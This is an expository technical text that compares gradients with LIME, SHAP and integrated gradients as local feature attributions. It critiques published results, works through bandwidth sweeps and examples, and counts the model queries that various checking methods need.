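The gradient's definition doesn't depend on a sampler, a bandwidth or a baseline, and for small enough changes the gradient predicts the output to any desired accuracy. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) try to make this a guarantee. They compare models whose output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ when one feature changes by up to $\delta$ with models whose output changes by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. Their proposition is that, for a suitable $\delta$, the gradient always tells the two kinds apart.

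This claim is too strong as stated, because one $\delta$ has to work for every differentiable model. A constant model and one that outputs $2\varepsilon t^2/\delta$ after a change of $t$ both have zero gradient at the anchor point, but the second model's output changes by $2\delta\varepsilon$ when $t=\delta$. The claim becomes true if the user knows that the second derivative never exceeds some $L$. Then any $\delta$ up to $\varepsilon/(2L)$ works, and the test is whether the absolute value of the partial derivative exceeds $\tfrac34\varepsilon$.

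So the gradient's meaning is precise, but someone who doesn't know $L$ can't tell how far from the anchor point it applies.

### The case for a finite neighbourhood

People rarely care about infinitesimal changes. An applicant wants to know what happens if their income rises by a few thousand, and a LIME fit over changes of that size is more direct evidence than the gradient. The fit also smooths over fluctuations in the model's output that are too small to matter.

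Bilodeau and colleagues tested several methods on two tasks, using changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. The first task was to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would. The second was to detect features to which the output was unusually sensitive. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with 10 neural networks for each dataset.

Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than random guessing on only some of the tabular tasks. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks were simpler, which made their gradients more useful.

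The experiment's version of LIME drew 100 Gaussian samples around the input with variance 0.1 and added a ridge penalty. It was essentially continuous LIME, so it should have behaved much like SmoothGrad, which used the same distribution. The experiment therefore has little bearing on LIME with bins or on/off features.

### Methods that depend on a distant baseline

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem applies to methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The gradient and continuous LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

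Suppose a user relies only on an attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as rising or falling. For a rich enough class of models, the worst-case rate of correct detections can't exceed the worst-case rate of false alarms, so in the worst case the user does no better than by flipping a coin.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value. For example, suppose two models each have one feature, with the baseline at 0 and the anchor point at 1. The first outputs $x$. The second rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x=0.8$ and then falls with slope $-1$, passing through 1 at the anchor point. Integrated gradients gives 1 for both, since both outputs go from 0 to 1. The gradient at the anchor point is $1$ for the first model and $-1$ for the second.

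On/off LIME also gives 1 for both models, because it queries only the points 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't formally include on/off LIME, but the same trick works, because changing a model between the corners it queries doesn't change the explanation.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case, at simple random models $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that complete and linear methods get the sign of the derivative wrong in 25–50% of cases, provided that $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1 over the baseline. That condition isn't enough, because with $n=2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.9, the sign is wrong in only about 1% of cases. If the baseline also averages zero, the sign is wrong in at least 25% of cases. Their experiments are better evidence that the problem is common, since SHAP and integrated gradients performed near random guessing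 on almost all the tasks.

As an alternative, they suggest querying the model directly about the change of interest. This can take a lot of queries when many features may change together. They estimate that detecting whether a 5% change in 10 features moves the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 queries for 90% sensitivity, even if the output never changes faster than the input.

### Does either explanation tell the user anything?

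In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of method. They start from what the user already knows, expressed as a class of possible models. The prediction at the anchor point narrows this class, and the explanation may narrow it further. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the user would otherwise have considered possible.

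By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, any polynomial, or any smooth function with a bounded gradient. The proof adds a tiny wiggle at the anchor point, which can give the model any gradient there, within the class's limits, but is too narrow to reach any of the other inputs. Gradients become informative once the user knows that they are bounded *and* can't change faster than some fixed rate. They are also informative for polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients.

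Explaining more predictions does not help. Günther and colleagues prove that if one gradient is uninformative, so is any finite number of them.

Their positive results also need careful reading, because "informative" can mean very little. Suppose the gradient is zero at the anchor point, its length never exceeds 1 anywhere, and it changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. The table shows how much the output could differ from the prediction at the anchor point.

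| Distance from the anchor point | Without the explanation | Knowing that the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±0.01 | ±0.0005 |
| 0.1 | ±0.1 | ±0.05 |
| 1 | ±1 | ±0.95 |

Very close to the anchor point the gradient settles almost everything. At a distance of 1 it barely helps.

A finite neighbourhood describes the model better than the gradient does when the model stays within some $\varepsilon$ of a straight line. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are uninformative about such a model, because small ripples can make the gradient arbitrary. But those ripples can change a continuous LIME slope by at most $0.80\,\varepsilon/\sigma$, as long as the samples stay where the model is nearly straight. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$, LIME gives the underlying slope to within 0.08, and so restricts the model's predictions at other inputs. This advantage disappears if the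 model could be any differentiable function, because an average over a neighbourhood is then compatible with any outputs at a finite number of other inputs.

One can object that training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, and that a wiggle hidden exactly at the anchor point is possible but unlikely. Günther and colleagues' definition is based on what a user can rule out with certainty, and they leave arguments from probability to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data, but they are concerned about high-stakes uses, where people rely on conclusions that may not follow.

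How serious this is in practice depends on the model. The worry seems justified for the ResNet-18 that Lee and colleagues studied, whose gradient was much less stable than its predictions. In some tasks, the tabular networks that Bilodeau and colleagues studied were evidently simple enough for gradients to predict the effect of moderate changes.

### Credit for features that the model isn't using

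In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) object that LIME gives credit to features that play no part in the prediction being explained. Their simplest model has six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. It outputs $x_1+x_2$ when $x_6\le0$ and $x_3+x_4$ otherwise. For an input with negative $x_6$, only the first two features appear in the formula, and the gradient is $(1,1,0,0,0,0)$.

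They ran the LIME package with default settings and measured what share of its top two features were the ones the model was using, leaving $x_6$ out of the scoring. LIME scored 53% on this model, and 43% and 44% on two more complicated ones. A global method that ignores the individual input scored 50% on all three. Their own method, which groups inputs where the same features matter and gives each group one explanation, scored 97% on the first model and 86% and 67% on the other two.

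They prove a corresponding result for Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, but so far they have only experiments for LIME. The formula for binned features explains most of their experimental results. With six features and the default bandwidth, about 52% of LIME's weighted samples have $x_6\le0$ when the anchor point does. The coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_3$ are therefore 52% and 48% of what they would be if their respective formulas always applied. Sampling noise can easily reverse a difference that small.

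LIME gives $x_3$ credit because the neighbourhood is wide, so a narrower one removes that credit. In continuous LIME, the slope of $x_1$ is the share of samples with $x_6\le0$, and the slope of $x_3$ is the share with $x_6>0$. For an anchor point with $x_6=-0.5$, these slopes are 0.84 and 0.16 at $\sigma=0.5$, and practically 1 and 0 at $\sigma=0.1$.

Whether the credit is a mistake again depends on which changes to the input matter. Suppose the anchor point has $x_1=x_2=0.2$, $x_3=x_4=0.9$ and $x_6=-0.5$, so that the output is 0.4. Raising $x_6$ to 0.1 switches the model to the other formula, and the output jumps to 1.8. The gradient with respect to $x_6$ is zero, but continuous LIME at $\sigma=0.5$ gives $x_6$ a slope of 0.68 because some of its samples cross the threshold. The gradient would score perfectly on Amoukou and Brunel's test, but only because the test leaves out the feature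 that could change the output most.

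## How can one check whether a LIME explanation has reached the gradient?

LIME's output doesn't show whether its coefficients are close to the gradient, even for a smooth model, where the question has a definite answer. To check, the user has to change the settings one at a time and see how the coefficients respond. The order matters because some changes are pointless until others have been made. Narrowing the samples, for example, is pointless while a penalty is still shrinking the coefficients.

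### Start with a function whose gradient is known

The fit can reach the gradient only if the features are continuous, binning is off, the samples centre on the anchor point, and no penalty pulls the coefficients to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks. Reading the settings is one way to confirm this. A safer way is to run the same configuration on functions simple enough to differentiate by hand:

- For $3x_1-2x_2$, the coefficients should be 3 and −2 at any width. If they aren't, the likely causes are bins, a penalty, or coefficients still expressed per standard deviation.
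- For $x_1^2$, the coefficient should be twice the anchor point's value, give or take sampling noise. With one standardised feature and the anchor point at 2, the package's default centring gives about 2.6 instead of 4.

Another check is to send the real model the same input twice. If the outputs differ, that noise will ruin a narrow fit, because the fit divides the noise by small steps.

None of this shows whether small steps make sense for the data. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added Gaussian noise to five numerical features of census records, and about 73% of the samples had impossible values, mostly negative capital gains or losses. Narrower noise wouldn't help much, because for someone with no capital gains, half the samples fall below zero however narrow the noise is.

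### New seeds, then narrower samples

Next, one can repeat the explanation with five or ten random seeds and compute the standard deviation of each coefficient. If a standard deviation is too large, more samples will reduce it. But all the runs use the same width, so the standard deviation doesn't measure any error the width causes.

To find that error, halve the sampling width and run everything again. With the LIME package, whose width comes from the training data, the way to do this is to supply a copy of the data squeezed towards the anchor point by the same factor. The package then measures distances in the squeezed units, so the kernel weights don't collapse. (To get slopes in the original units, divide the coefficients by the squeezed standard deviations.)

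Here is a sweep for a model with one gentle curve and one ripple,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\Phi(2.5x_1)+0.1\sin(20x_2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, written $\Psi$ in earlier sections. At the origin the gradient is $(1.00,\,2.00)$. With unlimited samples, continuous LIME gives the averaged gradient, which is

$$\beta_1=\frac{0.997}{\sqrt{1+6.25\sigma^2}},\qquad \beta_2=2e^{-200\sigma^2}.$$

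| Sampling width $\sigma$ | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ | $R^2$ on the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

At the largest width in the table, only $x_1$ matters in the explanation, while at the smallest, $x_2$ matters twice as much as $x_1$. The ranking flips at a width of about 0.06. With 5,000 samples, the coefficients vary between seeds by less than 0.02 at every width in the table, so every row would pass the seed check, including those whose coefficients are far from the gradient.

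The zero for $x_2$ is a false plateau. Someone who starts at 1 and keeps halving gets 0.00 at 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and might reasonably stop there, but the next values are 0.09, 0.92, 1.65, 1.90 and 1.98.

For a smooth model and symmetric samples, the error in LIME's coefficients is proportional to $\sigma^2$ as they converge to the gradient. Each halving of $\sigma$ should therefore change a coefficient by about a quarter as much as the previous halving did. The last three values for $x_2$ roughly fit this pattern, changing by 0.26 and then 0.07. The misfit, $1-R^2$, should also shrink at least fourfold per halving once the samples are close enough, provided the gradient isn't zero. In the table it falls from 0.19 to 0.10 and then rises to 0.30, which is a clear warning that the model has structure smaller than the cloud of samples.

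Even this pattern can be misleading. If the ripple is ten times lower and ten times finer, $0.01\sin(200x_2)$, the gradient is still $(1.00,\,2.00)$. But as the width shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the coefficients go from $(0.80,\,0.00)$ to $(0.97,\,0.00)$ and $R^2$ rises from 0.98 to 0.99, so the coefficients appear to converge to $(1,0)$. A sweep can prove that coefficients haven't converged, but proving that they have also requires knowing a limit on how sharply the model bends.

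On real data, halving the kernel bandwidth once can be enough to raise doubts. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on 80% of the German Credit dataset, which covers 1,000 people and 20 features. They used LIME to explain the predictions for the rest, first with a bandwidth equal to the median distance between people in the data and then with half that bandwidth. The halving changed the sign of 20% of the LIME coefficients.

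Halving the bandwidth is more than the slight change they describe. With the package's kernel, the weight of a sample at a distance equal to the original bandwidth drops from 0.61 to 0.14. Some of the sign flips may also be sampling noise, since a coefficient near zero can change sign between two runs at the *same* bandwidth. And a random forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so neither set of coefficients was converging to anything useful. Still, the result shows that the choice of bandwidth matters even to a user who reads only the signs.

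### Compare with a derivative

If the model is a neural network whose internals are available, automatic differentiation gives the gradient directly. There is then little reason to use LIME as a substitute, but comparing its coefficients with the gradient is a good way to test a LIME configuration before using it on a similar model available only through a commercial interface. Both must be calculated for the same output and in the same units. Common mistakes are to compare a gradient with respect to standardised inputs with coefficients for the raw inputs, or a gradient of the class score with a LIME fit to the probability.

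With query access only, one can estimate the gradient by finite differences. In the example, steps of 0.001 along each feature give $(1.00,\,2.00)$ from three queries. Too large a step can give a wrong estimate. A step of 0.157, for instance, covers half a ripple and gives zero for $x_2$. Repeating the calculation with a step ten times smaller reveals the error, as long as the model's outputs have enough digits.

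If the derivative and the LIME coefficients differ by several times the standard deviation between seeds, sampling noise does not explain the difference. The difference may still be acceptable if the user cares about a wider neighbourhood. If the derivative and coefficients agree, the coefficients are close to the gradient at this anchor point, but another input may need a different kernel width. The comparison is useless for a tree or a forest.

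### R² on which neighbourhood?

$R^2$ depends on where the samples fall, so a value means little unless the neighbourhood is stated. Burger measured this effect for a small neural network on a two-feature problem, explaining 50 points on its decision boundary with Gaussian samples of width 1 and a logistic curve as the surrogate. The score, which works like $R^2$, averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.26 within a distance of 0.3 from the anchor point, where 4.3% of the samples fell. With 16 features and the same width, almost no samples would fall that close, so the overall score would not measure the fit around the anchor point.

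The same problem is worse in the sweep, where the surrogate fitted at width 0.3 has an $R^2$ of 0.90 on its own samples but only 0.20 on samples of width 0.01. A user who wants the gradient should therefore compute $R^2$ on fresh samples close to the anchor point. The exact gradient has an $R^2$ of about −25 when used as a surrogate on samples of width 1, so a user who wants the trend over a wide region shouldn't expect the gradient to score well there.

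A high $R^2$ doesn't determine the coefficients either. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an applied paper on energy systems, takes a high local $R^2$ to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. But at width 0.3 in the sweep, $R^2$ is 0.90 even though the feature with the larger derivative has a coefficient of zero.

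Another of Burger's experiments used a random forest trained on census records as the black box. Shuffling each feature's values among LIME's samples changed the top-ranked feature for 20% of people, while drawing new samples without shuffling changed it for 8%. The surrogates' squared error on held-out records barely changed, from 0.0064 to 0.0066.

### What the selection methods optimise

Several methods are designed to choose LIME's bandwidth or sample size automatically, but they mostly optimise stability or prediction error rather than closeness to the gradient.

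In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) compute two scores from repeated runs of LIME, ten in their credit-risk example. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often two runs' 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap. They acknowledge that a stable explanation may still approximate the model poorly.

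The coefficients index is also a weak test of stability. Two correct 95% intervals of equal length overlap more than 99% of the time, whether the coefficients scatter by 0.01 or by 10. A low score therefore suggests that the intervals are too short. They are likely to be too short at narrow bandwidths, because the formula averages the weighted errors over all samples, including those with almost no weight. The standard deviation of the coefficients across seeds is easier to interpret.

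*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) instead measures stability by the cosine similarity between explanations. This ignores their length, so it can't detect a penalty that shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. In the sweep at width 1, runs would agree almost perfectly by this measure, but their cosine similarity with the gradient is only 0.45.

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) chooses a bandwidth that balances stability against fit, because widening the kernel makes explanations more stable but lowers $R^2$. The user sets an acceptable $R^2$, such as 0.9, and the method searches for the largest bandwidth that achieves it. The paper describes LIME's objective as finding the tangent plane, whose slopes are the gradient, but choosing the largest bandwidth moves the explanation as far from that plane as the $R^2$ target allows.

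The rule also assumes that $R^2$ falls steadily as the neighbourhood widens. In the sweep it doesn't, and $R^2$ equals 0.9 at three different widths:

| Width at which $R^2=0.9$ | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.19 |

OptiLIME's search function has equally high peaks at all three, so if it were used to choose this sampling width, it could return any of them, with either feature ranked first. Gaudel and colleagues, whose S-LIME does have the gradient as its limit, pick the width with the highest $R^2$. Here that leads to the gradient if the search includes very small widths, but a search that stops at 0.1 selects a width of about 0.35, on the false plateau.

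*S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) presents a different method with the same name, which chooses the number of samples. It adds features one at a time, and at each step uses a hypothesis test to check whether the best candidate would still beat the runner-up on a fresh set of samples. If the test is inconclusive, the method calculates how many samples it would need for a conclusive result and starts again. For instance, a p-value of 0.2 means that it needs nearly four times as many samples to reach 0.05.

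For a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, repeated runs of ordinary LIME with 1,000 samples often gave different answers for the most important input, with an average overlap of 0.37 for one patient and 0.31 for another. With up to 100,000 samples, the overlap was 1.0 for both.

One of their own tests illustrates how little this has to do with the gradient. The model is

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.05)^2+5.2x_4+5x_5$$

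at the point $(0.51,\,0.49,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. They give the expected order of selection as $x_3,x_1,x_2,x_4,x_5$. But the derivatives are about 10.9 for $x_1$ and 11.3 for $x_2$, so the gradient puts $x_2$ ahead of $x_1$. The method's runs agreed with each other perfectly, and that score would be the same whichever of the two they had all put first.

More recent methods have moved towards other targets:

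- Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, place the queries so as to estimate the slopes precisely from few of them. They say outright that they want the model's average behaviour in a neighbourhood, not the gradient. With one feature, their design comes down to two points on either side of the anchor point, which is a central difference with a wide step.
- Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, minimise prediction error with a surrogate made of hinged straight pieces, and report errors 65% lower than LIME's on average. A feature's attribution combines the coefficients of all its hinges. For $|x|$, the two arms have a coefficient of 1 each, which add up to 2, although the derivative is 1 or −1.
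- Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, work with on/off features and prove how many samples are enough for their error guarantee. Their contributions must add up to the prediction itself. A model that always outputs 0.08 would therefore get at least one non-zero coefficient, though no feature has any effect.

*BayLIME* (2020) states that there is no effective way to find the best kernel settings, so users try several and check whether the explanations make sense. This test is risky because explanations from a false plateau can also make sense.

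### What the checks cost

The table compares the number of model queries for a table with 20 features.

| Method | Queries |
|---|---|
| Automatic differentiation | one forward and one backward pass |
| Forward differences | 21 |
| Central differences | 40 |
| LIME, package default | 5,000 |
| Stability indices, ten default runs | 50,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues' test | up to a cap of 10,000 or 100,000 in their experiments |
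| OptiLIME, 60 bandwidths tried | 300,000 |

The OptiLIME figure assumes one default run for each of the 60 bandwidths the search tried in the paper's toy example. Some users draw far fewer samples. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 per explanation, with a ridge penalty and a kernel width of 0.1. This takes little compute, but if the samples spread as widely as the package's do, the coefficients are likely to be near zero.

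The queries are often practical for tabular data. Visani and colleagues computed their stability indices in 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. The number of queries matters more when the model is slow or every prediction needs an explanation. Stadler and colleagues point out that explaining every prediction could multiply the number of model evaluations by 5,000.

Finite differences lose their advantage when there are very many features. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so forward differences take 268,204 queries, while a gradient still takes one backward pass. Using LIME instead doesn't help, because an unpenalised fit needs at least as many queries.

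For a smooth model with 20 features and precise outputs, the useful check that needs the fewest queries is to compute forward differences at two step sizes. This takes 41 queries, less than a hundredth of the number used in a default LIME run.
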